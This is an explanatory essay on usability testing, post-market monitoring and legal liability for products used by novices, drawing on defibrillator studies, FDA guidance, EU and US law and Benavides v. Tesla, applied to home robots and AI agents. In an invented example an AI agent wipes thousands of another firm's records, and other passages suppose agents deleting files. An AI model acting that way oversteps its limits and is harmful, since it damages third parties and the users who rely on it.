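In the main study, Philips recruited 124 people who had never handled a defibrillator. It randomly chose 61 of them to attempt a mock rescue guided only by the device's voice and pictures, while the other 63 watched a short training video first. All 124 used the device safely. The success rate was 87% without the video and 89% with it.

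Philips was right to count safety and success separately. When a rescue attempt fails, the patient is usually little worse off than if nobody had owned a defibrillator, so FDA could accept that about one person in eight failed. An unsafe use, such as touching the patient during the shock, could injure someone who was in no danger before. The same distinction applies to AI agents, because failing to book a gym class only disappoints the user, while removing another customer from the waiting list harms that customer.

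Philips also tested the printed instructions on 353 people, 178 of whom then attempted a rescue. All of them used the device safely. Those who had read the quick reference guide succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 83% for those who had read the owner's manual. A maker that adds a page to the manual for every new hazard may make the rest of it less useful.

Results for one model may not apply to another that does the same job. In *Automated external defibrillator use by untrained bystanders* (2004), researchers gave each of four AED models to a different group of 16 untrained volunteers. With two of the models, 50% and 44% of the pads did not go directly on the manikin's skin, because volunteers left the lining on or stuck the pads over clothing. With the other two models, every pad went on bare skin. But if the researchers had checked only for that, they would have missed that volunteers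 using one of these models misplaced a pad in 56% of uses, by enough that the shock might have been less effective.

### Recruiting people who resemble the buyers

FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) gives general advice on such tests. The agency revised it in August 2026, but *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), an article from the consultancy Emergo by UL, reports that the core expectations stayed the same.

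Under the 2016 text, the maker identifies the critical tasks, which could cause serious harm if the user does them wrongly or not at all. It then watches at least 15 people from each distinct group of users perform them. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks with the product or differ in abilities that affect how they use it. A household robot might need separate groups for the adults who set it up, frail people who live with it, older children, and installers, for a total of at least 60 participants.

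The FDA excludes the maker's own employees as test participants except in rare cases, such as when only they will service the equipment. Employees know where the stop control is and what each message means, and they may have seen earlier versions fail. Emergo by UL advises against using prominent experts for a similar reason.

Results from early adopters can be just as misleading, even though they are real customers. Suppose 5% of enthusiasts and 40% of ordinary buyers can't find a robot's stop control. If enthusiasts make up 90% of the first customers, 8.5% of those customers won't find it. If enthusiasts later make up only 20% of customers, 33% won't find it on the same robot.

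Participants also stop being novices quickly. Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, tested 236 medical students in their first week of study, before and after brief instruction, and found that they were faster the second time. A maker that invites the same novices back to test each new version will soon be testing experienced users.

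### Making the test realistic

FDA recommends that tests include whatever would affect people in real use, such as dim light, competing alarms, distractions and simultaneous tasks. If most buyers will get no training, the participants should get none either. If buyers will be trained, the maker should wait between an hour and several days after training participants before testing them, because people forget. The manual should be available, but nobody should tell participants to read it. A telephone helper must not be in the room or guide them through the test.

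In a test of a robot mower, the tester could have a child ask for a snack while a parent is laying the boundary wire, then have it start to rain. In a test of an AI agent, the participant could have to finish a report before a meeting in ten minutes. Using the participant's own work, or a convincing copy, also helps because people may take less care with invented files.

FDA advises against asking participants to think aloud in the final test, because people don't normally do this when they use a device. The observer should record close calls, which are dangerous mistakes that the participant corrects in time, and ask about them afterwards. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still attached to the patient. Two others make no mistake but say that the same screen confused them. The maker should treat all five cases as evidence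 that the screen is badly designed, rather than blame the first three participants for carelessness.

Makers often want to fix such a problem with a warning or more training. FDA doesn't accept this without new data showing that it works, or a promise to fix the design in a later version. It does accept that some errors will remain. In another example, people who have read a warning about infection still don't disinfect a finger before pricking it, because "that's just not how I do it". FDA would accept this because further redesign probably wouldn't change the habit and the benefits of the blood test outweigh the risk of infection.

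### Three studies for non-prescription drugs

A defibrillator gives its user instructions at each step, but someone who buys medicine in a shop has only the label. Companies seeking to sell a drug without a prescription may therefore have to run up to three kinds of study, each on a different kind of mistake buyers could make.

A label comprehension study tests whether people understand the instructions. FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) recommends questions that make people apply the label, such as how many teaspoons to give an eight-year-old who weighs 52 pounds. The maker of a robotic mower could describe a garden with a pond and ask where the boundary wire should go. FDA wants labels written for a reading age of about ten, and wants the study to include people who read poorly. Researchers have to test participants' reading directly, because years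 of schooling don't reliably show how well someone reads.

The company sets a target before the study, and the product passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above it. If the target is 80% and 85 of 100 people answer correctly, the product fails, because the true rate could plausibly be as low as 77%. If 340 of 400 answer correctly, the lower end is about 81% and the product passes. This rule gives companies a reason to run larger studies, whereas a simple pass mark would make it easier to pass by luck with a small one.

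A self-selection study tests whether the right people choose the product. FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) sorts participants by whether the drug suits them and whether they would take it. Here is an invented version for 200 people considering a robot mower, 50 of whom have lawns that are too steep for it:

| | Lawn is suitable | Lawn is too steep |
|---|---|---|
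| Would buy it | 140 | 20 |
| Would not buy it | 10 | 30 |

Overall, 170 of the 200 people (85%) choose correctly. But of the 50 who shouldn't buy the mower, 20 (40%) would buy it. FDA lets the company choose in advance which of these figures to use as its main result, based on what matters most for safety. For a mower that could slide into a pond, the 40% matters more. FDA also suggests recruiting extra people who should not use the product, since an ordinary sample may include very few of them.

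An actual-use study lets people take the product home and use it as they like. The other two studies can't replace it because, as FDA warns, understanding a label does not predict behaviour. For example, most people who leave a mower running while they are out probably understand the instruction not to do so.

If too many people choose a product that doesn't suit them, its maker can add a check. Under a rule that FDA (2022) proposed and later adopted, a company can sell some drugs without a prescription if it adds a step, such as an online questionnaire, that ensures people choose or use them correctly. A drone's app could similarly ask about power lines and footpaths before the first flight. But people may give whatever answers let them fly, so the maker has to test the questionnaire too.

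### How much fifteen people can show

Suppose a problem affects 10% of users. The chance that 15 testers all avoid it is 0.9 to the power of 15, or 21%, so there is a 79% chance that at least one of them reveals it. For a problem that affects 1% of users, the chance is only 14%.

By the same arithmetic, if 18% of all users would fail, there is still about a 5% chance that all 15 testers will succeed. So if none of the 15 fail, the upper 95% confidence bound on the true failure rate is about 18%. The table gives the figures for larger tests.

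| Testers | Chance of revealing a problem that affects 10% of users | 1% of users | 0.1% of users | Upper bound on the failure rate if nobody fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 79% | 14% | 1.5% | 18% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 45% | 6% | 5% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% | 1% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% | 0.1% |

The fact that all 15 sixth-graders kept clear of the manikin therefore doesn't rule out that one child in six would touch it. Philips had much stronger evidence from its mock rescues, in which a total of 332 people used the device without an unsafe act. If the studies were similar enough to combine, the upper bound on the share of users who would act unsafely is about 0.9%.

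FDA describes the test with 15 people as mainly qualitative, meant to find which part of the design causes an error rather than to measure risk. It chose 15 partly because of a 2003 study by Faulkner, who had 60 people use the same software. Random samples of 15 from that group found 97% of the known problems on average, and never less than 90%. But the known problems would not include a rare one that none of the 60 encountered. FDA also notes that the chance of finding a problem varies with the person, the task and the setting, so no formula gives the correct sample size.

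Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A maker might try to save money by having 30 people do 100 trials each. But if one user in 20 habitually reaches under a mower while it is switched on and the other 19 never do, there is a 21% chance that a group of 30 will include nobody who does. The maker would then see 3,000 trials without a failure, although 5% of its customers would put their hands near the blade.

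Automated testing can supply some of the missing evidence. Suppose 15 out of 15 householders keep a child off the lawn, and a sensor detects a child-sized dummy in 600 out of 600 trials. The 95% upper bounds on their failure rates are 18% for the householders and 0.5% for the sensor. Their product is 0.09%, just under 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the bounds is valid only if the two fail independently, but long grass, for example, could hide a child from both the householder and the sensor. The overall confidence is also somewhat below 95%, because either bound could be wrong.

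### Trials in ordinary homes

Some failures appear only when people use a product at home. FDA gives the example of a home dialysis machine, where a test in a conference room might not predict how people use the machine at home. It recommends simulated tests first, so that the product is reasonably safe before anyone takes it home. Researchers then have to observe as much home use as they can, because people's own reports can be incomplete or wrong.

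Home trials can reveal problems that mock rescues miss. NIH's *Automated External Defibrillators and CPR Are Equally Helpful for Sudden Cardiac Arrest* (2008) describes the first study of AEDs in the home, which found them safe and easy to use but underused. Bardy, Lee and colleagues reported the trial in *Home use of automated external defibrillators for sudden cardiac arrest*. About 7,000 people who had survived a heart attack took part, and half of them received a device. Over about three years, 6.4% of those with a device died, compared with 6.5% of those without one. Households used the devices on only 32 patients, partly because nobody saw about half of the cardiac arrests that happened at home, which mock rescues could not have predicted because they always have a rescuer present.

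A home trial of a robot or an AI agent should last at least several weeks, since drivers using partial automation became less attentive within a month. Recent trials of agents are more like FDA's simulated tests. Yan's took about 11 minutes, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recruited employees of a technology company. There is even less evidence for humanoids, since NEO had not yet reached its buyers in early November 2026. A maker that needs evidence from home use now will probably have to run its own trial.

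Defibrillators are also an easier case than household robots. Someone using an AED gives it their full attention for a few minutes, whereas a robot works for years, mostly while its owner is thinking about something else. FDA's methods work well for testing setup and emergency stops, but they are less useful for finding out whether anyone will still be watching the robot in the third month.

### Releasing the product in stages

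No trial of affordable size will reveal every rare hazard, so the first customers are in effect part of the test. A staged release limits how many customers a mistake can hurt. The maker sells a small number of systems, studies what happens and then decides whether to sell more.

The more a maker expands use at each stage, the more serious injuries the next stage could bring, even after a stage with none. If 100 robots work for 20,000 hours without a serious injury, the true rate could still be about 3 in 20,000 hours. A next stage of 200,000 hours could then bring about 30 injuries, and one of 40,000 hours about 6. The same ratios apply to any product. But doubling the fleet each time takes seven steps to get from 100 robots to 10,000, whereas tenfold increases take two.

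Each stage must also last long enough for hazards to appear. A mower on sale only since March has not yet been used during the school holidays, and a spray drone needs to be observed for a whole season. An agent's user may not look for a deleted file until months later.

The people in the early stages also have to resemble later buyers. If the maker sells to whoever orders first, it will mostly get enthusiasts. It could instead draw names at random from the waiting list and offer a discount to households that would not otherwise have bought the robot so soon.

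### Usage logs and near misses

A useful log records how long the product ran, which safeguards were on, when a safeguard acted, and what the user did next.

Near misses give an earlier warning than injuries because there are more of them. If a mower makes 200 emergency stops for every injury, the maker may notice a rise in emergency stops months before it could detect a rise in injuries. But the ratio can change. A better sensor will cause more emergency stops and fewer injuries, so engineers have to examine a sample of the stops instead of only counting them.

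Logs can also make the most dangerous users look like the safest. If a drone records a near miss only when obstacle avoidance stops the drone, it will record none for an operator who has turned avoidance off. The maker should therefore treat hours of use with each safeguard switched off as a warning sign, even if the drone has recorded no near misses.

Even a good log rarely shows why someone did something. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2026) lists a December 2025 accident involving a drone that was searching for a missing person at night. When its battery ran low, the drone automatically began to fly home. The operator cancelled the return, flew the drone by hand and hit a power line they had not seen. A log would record the cancellation, but the maker would have to ask whether the operator distrusted the warning, didn't understand it, or thought the search was worth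 the risk. Each reason suggests a different change to the design.

### Accident reports and what they miss

In the US, makers and sellers of consumer products must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Since December 2024, EU rules have required manufacturers to report serious accidents caused by their consumer products. US rules for small commercial drones require the pilot to report a serious injury, or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. A spray drone that crashes into its owner's crops and destroys only itself may not meet that threshold, although the same fault in another drone could kill someone.

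AI agents fit these rules poorly, because most of the harm they do is to files, money and privacy. Under the adopted text of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, makers have had to report severe security incidents since September 2026, but it is not necessarily a security incident when an agent misunderstands a request and erases a folder. Makers should run their own reporting schemes for such cases, with a button in the product that lets users file a report in a few seconds.

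Accident reports are often incomplete or inaccurate. The AAIB warns that its short entries rely wholly or largely on what the person in charge of the aircraft reported, and that it cannot guarantee their accuracy. Users have little reason to report an accident if they might lose a certificate or a warranty as a result.

A maker can estimate how many incidents it is missing by comparing two sources. Suppose customers report 40 incidents, logs record 50, and 20 appear in both. The logs contain half of the incidents that customers reported, so if the sources are independent, the logs probably contain about half of all incidents, which puts the total at about 100. The two sources together contain 70, so about 30 are missing. The true total is probably higher, because serious incidents are more likely to appear in both sources, which makes each source look more complete than it is.

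Reports can also reveal faults that novice tests would miss. After defibrillators had been on the market for years, FDA received about 72,000 reports of failures, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. From 2005, manufacturers carried out 111 recalls affecting more than two million devices, and FDA decided to require a stricter approval process. The failure rate can't be calculated from these reports because they don't include how often the devices worked. Still, they show that testing a new, working device in a mock rescue is not enough, because a device may hang on a wall for years before anyone uses it.

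### When to tighten a limit or recall

The maker should decide before launch how many incidents will make it act, because once the product is selling well, managers will find it easy to explain away each new injury.

Suppose the safety case for a mower allows one minor injury per 100,000 hours, and the fleet runs for 300,000 hours a month. At that rate, the maker should expect an average of three injuries a month, with more in some months by chance. If it investigates whenever there are eight or more, it will have a false alarm in about 1% of months, but if the true injury rate doubles, it will detect the change in only about one month in four. With a threshold of six, it will have a false alarm about once a year and detect a doubling in more than half of months. Because an investigation costs far less than a recall, the lower threshold is usually better for deciding when to investigate.

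For severe harm, a single case should be enough for the maker to act. If a mower cuts off a child's finger, the maker shouldn't wait to see whether it happens again.

The maker's response depends on the fault. If robots are bumping into people too hard, an update can lower their top speed overnight. If a blade guard cracks in cold weather, software can only stop the mower until someone replaces the part. The maker should prepare tighter limits before launch and test them with users, because a sudden restriction can be dangerous for someone who depends on the robot.

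A recall also has to reach the owners. US rules require makers of AEDs to be able to find users promptly. Philips put an enrolment form in the box for this purpose, according to FDA's 2004 announcement, reproduced in ScienceBlog's *FDA Clears Over-the-Counter Sale of Defibrillator*. Many people won't return such a form, and anyone who buys a device second-hand won't be on the list. A robot or drone that connects to the internet can show the notice and stay locked until someone has read it, but a farm drone that is always offline may never receive it.

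### Updates that make old evidence stale

When a maker changes a product, it analyses which parts the change affects, directly or indirectly, and the FDA allows it to limit new testing to those parts. This works well for physical parts. If a mower gets a larger stop button, the maker needs to test whether people can find and press it, but the evidence about the boundary wire is still valid.

Relying on user data from an earlier version works less well for an AI agent. A new model may word its requests differently, make different mistakes and attempt tasks that the old one refused, so it is hard to identify a part of the product that has stayed the same. If users caught 60% of the old model's errors, they may catch only 30% of the new one's, because a more capable model tends to make more plausible errors.

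Testing every release with novices would be impossible for a product that changes as often as OpenClaw. Its maker could save these trials for changes to the model, the defaults, the approval prompts or the stop control. It would also need to run a small trial with new participants at regular intervals, in case minor changes have added up.

The same problem affects hours of safe operation. Suppose a fleet has run for a million hours without a serious injury, but only 30,000 of those hours came after an update to the software that controls the robot's arm. The upper bound on the rate of serious injuries caused by the arm is then about 1 in 10,000 hours, not 1 in 333,000. If the update did not affect the wheels and the battery, the older hours still count as evidence about those parts.

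### Privacy

The most informative logs from a home robot are videos of the home, and those from an office agent contain the user's email. Many people would refuse to share either. The logs also include visitors and correspondents who have not consented.

For most purposes, the maker doesn't need the content of users' files or messages. A record such as "The agent tried to delete 214 files, the check blocked it, and the user allowed it 3 seconds later" shows a likely failure of supervision without including file names. But a record like that can't show that the agent sent a harmless-looking message to the wrong person. For such cases, the product could keep a detailed record on the user's device for a week or two and send it to the maker only if the user reports a problem and agrees to share it.

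Owners who agree to share their logs may differ from those who refuse. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 owners share their logs and have 8 accidents, while the other 6,000 have 30. A maker that scales up from the shared logs will estimate 20 accidents in total instead of 38. It can check for this bias by comparing the two groups' warranty repairs, or other data it has on all owners. It can also pay a random sample of owners to accept fuller monitoring for a few months, with clear consent from everyone in the household. The FDA advises makers to consult an ethics board about consent and privacy before tests in real use, and a paid trial in people's homes raises the same concerns.

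## Deciding who is responsible in law

When a product harms someone despite its safeguards, a court may have to decide whether the maker or the user must pay. A maker that expects to pay for its users' mistakes has more reason to prevent them, though legal responsibility doesn't make a householder any better at watching a mower. The law also imposes some design requirements directly.

Who is legally responsible depends on the country, the product and the kind of harm. In an invented example, a flower shop owner uses an AI agent to order stock from a wholesaler, which lets customers log in to its order system. On the first day, the agent asks to delete an old order and the owner clicks "always allow". A month later, the owner asks the agent to tidy up, and it deletes 4,000 of the wholesaler's records, including other shops' orders. The wholesaler loses $30,000 from missed deliveries and restoring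 the records.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on makers, which it calls providers, and some on deployers. *Article 3*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its authority, except in "a personal non-professional activity". The shop owner is therefore a deployer, but a householder who uses the same agent to plan a holiday is not.

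The strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems, including AI used to hire staff or decide who gets a loan, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". They must also follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. A firm can meet these duties by choosing and training its staff.

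The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The maker can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

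When the customer is a household, there is no deployer under the Act to carry out the second kind of measure. A maker that sells a high-risk system to households would therefore be wise to build in every measure it relies on. The article doesn't explicitly require this, but it does require oversight to be effective and suited to the context of use.

None of these high-risk duties applied in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. A maker that lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design, so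 a maker that updates its product often may lose this exemption sooner.

The Omnibus also moved machinery, which includes robot mowers, out of most of the AI Act. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's design requirements, including human oversight. These must apply by August 2, 2028. The Omnibus doesn't list Article 26 among the provisions to carry over. The change makes little difference to householders, who were never deployers, but for a farm business with a high-risk autonomous machine, it removes the AI Act's duty to put a competent person in charge.

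Ordering flowers is not a high-risk use, so neither article would apply to the shop's agent even after 2027. The owner has only a general duty on AI literacy, which the Omnibus weakened. Businesses used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to take measures to support their staff's learning, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. An owner who works alone may have nobody to train. The Act also gives the supplier no right to compensation.

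### Safety rules for consumer products and machines

Two other EU laws apply before a product hurts anyone. The General Product Safety Regulation has applied since December 2024 to consumer products, where more specific rules don't already cover the risk. A product must be safe in normal and reasonably foreseeable use, and the maker must consider people at particular risk, such as children and older people. The regulation also covers products meant for professionals if consumers are likely to use them, so a maker can't avoid it by labelling a drone that hobby gardeners buy "for professional use".

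The Machinery Regulation will replace an older directive on January 20, 2027. It requires makers to assess foreseeable misuse and to follow the same order of preference as ISO 12100, with safer design first and warnings last. Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have a supervisory function, which sends a person information about the machine and lets them stop it remotely. The machine must not run while this function is inactive.

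That requirement ensures that a supervisor can receive an alert, but not that anyone will read it. For example, a mower could send its alerts to a parent who is in a meeting with their phone on silent.

Authorities enforce both laws, for example by ordering a recall. Neither would help the flower shop's supplier, because the agent is not a machine and the deletion endangered nobody's health. But a breach of a safety rule can make it much easier for an injured person to win compensation under a third EU law.

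### When a product is defective in the EU

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets people claim compensation from the maker of a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. It expressly covers software, which the 1985 directive it replaces does not mention. It applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The EU corrected the original wording, "after 9 December", in May 2026 because it would have left products first sold on that day under neither directive. For years, courts will apply different rules to two mowers of the same model if one reached the market in November 2026 and the other in January 2027.

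Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court has to consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and any ability the product has to learn after sale. According to the directive's introductory notes, foreseeable use includes some misuse, for example by a machine operator who loses concentration or by a child, and a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A maker therefore can't rely on a warning in the manual to excuse a design that predictably hurts inattentive people. But an older product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

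The directive treats a careless user differently depending on who gets hurt. If a drone's defect and its operator's carelessness together injure a bystander, the maker owes the bystander full compensation, though national law may let it recover some of the money from the operator. If the same accident injures the operator, a court can reduce or refuse the operator's compensation. Under these rules, the woman hit by a spray drone in Jiangsu could have claimed full compensation from the maker if she had shown the drone was defective, even though its operator had switched off obstacle avoidance.

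After the sale, a maker is still liable for defects that come from its software updates, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety, as long as the software is within its control. It can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at any point during its period of control. A maker that keeps updating an agent therefore has to keep up with research on how agents fail. Member states can withdraw this defence. Terms and conditions can't exclude or limit liability to the injured person.

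If the maker is outside the EU, the importer is liable too. A business that substantially modifies a product without the maker's authority and then supplies it also counts as a maker. This could include an installer who sells robots with their force limits removed. Where safety law doesn't define a substantial change, a change counts as substantial only if the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee it. A maker that lists such tampering as foreseeable may therefore find it harder to pass responsibility to the installer. Omitting it would do little to protect the maker, because a court can consider foreseeable use whether or not the maker listed it.

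### Proving the defect

An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A householder can't easily do this for a robot whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers in a neural network, so the directive makes proof easier in several ways.

A court must presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if the maker failed to disclose relevant evidence when required to. It must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use, for example if a mower's blade kept turning after someone lifted the machine. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant shows is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

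A claimant who has made a plausible case can ask for relevant evidence the maker holds. Obvious requests would be the safety case, the results of tests on novices and the product's usage logs. Courts must protect trade secrets, but they can still order a maker to disclose them.

This gives makers mixed incentives. A log showing that thousands of users switch off a sensor could help a claimant, so a company's lawyers might prefer not to collect it. But the maker would then have no logs to show that its product worked properly, and their absence may help the claimant argue that proof is excessively difficult. A candid safety case could also help a claimant, but a maker that named a hazard and explained why it accepted it is probably still easier to defend than one that overlooked a hazard everybody could have predicted.

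### Losses the directive leaves out

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. The table shows how these rules apply to losses that a defective robot or agent might cause.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A broken wrist | Yes |
| A medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
| A laptop used for both work and home, which a robot crushes | Yes |
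| A laptop used only for work | No |
| Deleted family photographs | Yes |
| A deleted contact list used for both work and home | Probably not |
| The defective robot itself | No |
| $500 that an agent spends by mistake | No |

Laptops and contact lists differ because the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, but covers data only if they "are not used for professional purposes". Many self-employed people keep work and family files on one computer, so they could receive compensation for the computer but not for much of the data on it. Even when the directive covers data, the payment may be small. A family could claim the cost of recovering its photographs, but would receive money for their sentimental value only if national law allowed it.

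The flower shop's supplier can't claim under the directive, because the supplier is a company and its order records are professional data. It would have to claim under national contract or negligence law, most likely against the shop owner. In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

The owner probably could not avoid liability by blaming the agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its wrong answers, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger who had relied on one. The decision doesn't bind European courts, but they are unlikely to accept the argument either, since software can't own money or pay damages. The owner could then try to recover the $30,000 from the agent's maker,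 but the maker's contract with business customers may limit what it has to pay.

### Product liability in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out Florida's rules, which resemble those of many other states. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in its intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. For example, if a mower's maker could have kept children's feet away from the blade with a $10 cover, the risk-utility test would favour an injured child's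 claim.

Neither test requires a product that can't hurt anyone. The court quotes a Florida ruling that product liability does not make the manufacturer "an insurer of all foreseeable accidents".

A maker can also be liable for an inadequate warning, even if the product is otherwise safe. The maker has no duty to warn of a danger that is obvious or that the user already knows about. If the user never read the warning, its poor wording usually can't have caused the injury, unless the maker's own fault kept the user from reading it. Claims of inadequate warning are therefore often weak when a novice user never opened the manual, and the injured person may instead have to show that the design was defective.

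Makers often defend themselves by arguing that the user misused the product. In many states, unforeseeable misuse can defeat a claim, while foreseeable misuse only reduces what the maker pays, because the jury assigns part of the fault to the user. Much of this legal argument concerns the same issues as the list of foreseeable misuse in a safety case.

These rules would probably not help the flower shop's supplier. Many states don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, and it is uncertain whether deleted data count as damaged property. The supplier could sue the shop owner for carelessness or for breaking the terms of the account. The owner could reply that a reasonable person would have trusted the agent, and that the supplier was careless to let one customer's login delete another customer's orders.

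### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a jury in Miami applied Florida's rules to a crash in which both the driver and the technology had failed. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo with Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, switched on. McGee dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The Chevrolet struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

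The court's order of June 2025 describes a driver who failed in all three duties of supervision. McGee had turned Autopilot on where the manual said not to use it, was not watching the road, and did not brake in time. A driver who was looking ahead could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at that speed. McGee had also pressed the accelerator, which overrode the car's 45 mph limit for that road. About a minute before the crash, the screen had shown a message that cruise control would not brake.

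But the order also describes weak safeguards. Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, to highways and limited-access roads, but the software did not enforce this limit and allowed drivers to use it on this two-lane rural road. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the parked vehicle without sounding an alert or braking. Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the crash. The car travelled about 46 metres in that time, which is less than most drivers would need to react and stop.

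Tesla also had evidence that this driver was not supervising the car. In three months, Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention. McGee often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash, McGee had already been locked out once and was one warning away from another lockout. An expert for the injured parties suggested disabling Autosteer for a week after three lockouts, or explaining to the driver the reason for each lockout.

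Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to dismiss the case before trial. It argued that the experts were in effect calling Autopilot defective because it didn't stop drivers from being irresponsible, and that industry guidance left drivers to decide when to use such features. The injured parties replied that General Motors had already restricted its system to suitable roads. Bloom let the claims about design and warnings go to a jury. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this was the first such case in which the victim was a third party rather than someone in the Tesla.

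McGee had admitted knowing that the driver was responsible, but Bloom pointed out that this does not settle whether a driver understands what the car will fail to do. McGee thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. The claim about warnings depended on whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision was obvious, not on whether everyone knows that distracted driving is dangerous. That claim survived partly because drivers might struggle to learn about the risks from a manual on the car's touchscreen (Stempel, 2025). Bloom dismissed the claims that this particular car was badly made and that Tesla had carelessly misrepresented it.

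The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. Compensation totaled about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

Under the EU's new directive, McGee's carelessness would not have reduced what the maker of a defective car owed these bystanders. Tesla would have owed the full $129 million instead of $42.6 million if the losses were valued the same way, which is unlikely because European courts usually award much less. But the directive only compensates people for losses, so it would not have provided the $200 million in punitive damages. In Florida, a jury can blame the user for most of the harm and still impose very large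 punitive damages on the maker.

After the trial, Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries and that it had no duty to warn. Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in early 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, and several outside groups filed arguments there in July 2026. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a filing from the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia. They want the court to reject the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $128 million if calculated from Tesla's share of the compensation.

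The appeal appeared to be still pending in early December 2026. Even if the verdict stands, one jury's decision does not bind other courts, and another jury might have divided the fault differently. Tesla did have evidence on its side. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot, and an expert for the injured parties conceded that McGee might have reached for the phone anyway. But the case shows that a maker can lose in court even when the user admits to being careless. It also shows that usage logs can be used against a maker that collects evidence of poor supervision and does too little about it.

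### The UK's approach to self-driving cars

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with this problem before a crash happens, by limiting which cars the government can authorise as self-driving. A car qualifies only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in order to intervene. A car like McGee's, which needs a driver to monitor it, would not qualify, and its driver would remain responsible.

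Each authorised car must have a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, that is responsible for how the car drives itself. The company must be financially sound and able to meet its obligations, and regulators can fine it or suspend the authorisation. It is an offence to give regulators false or misleading safety information, or to market an unauthorised car in a way that could confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

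Someone who sits in the driving seat while the car drives itself is called the user-in-charge. This person can't be guilty of offences that arise from how the car drove, such as speeding or dangerous driving. They must still be fit to drive, and they keep other duties, such as insuring the car and making sure children wear seat belts. If the car asks them to take over, their immunity ends after a set period. The car has to allow enough time for the handover and deal safely with someone who doesn't respond. Some self-driving vehicles will have no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator with legal duties will have to supervise the journey remotely.

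The immunity covers criminal offences. For compensation, an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the car's insurer pay the victims of a crash the car causes while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the maker.

Most of this is not yet in effect. The government said in June 2025 that it aimed to implement the whole 2024 Act in the second half of 2027, with small trials of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. On that timetable, drivers could not rely on the immunity in December 2026.

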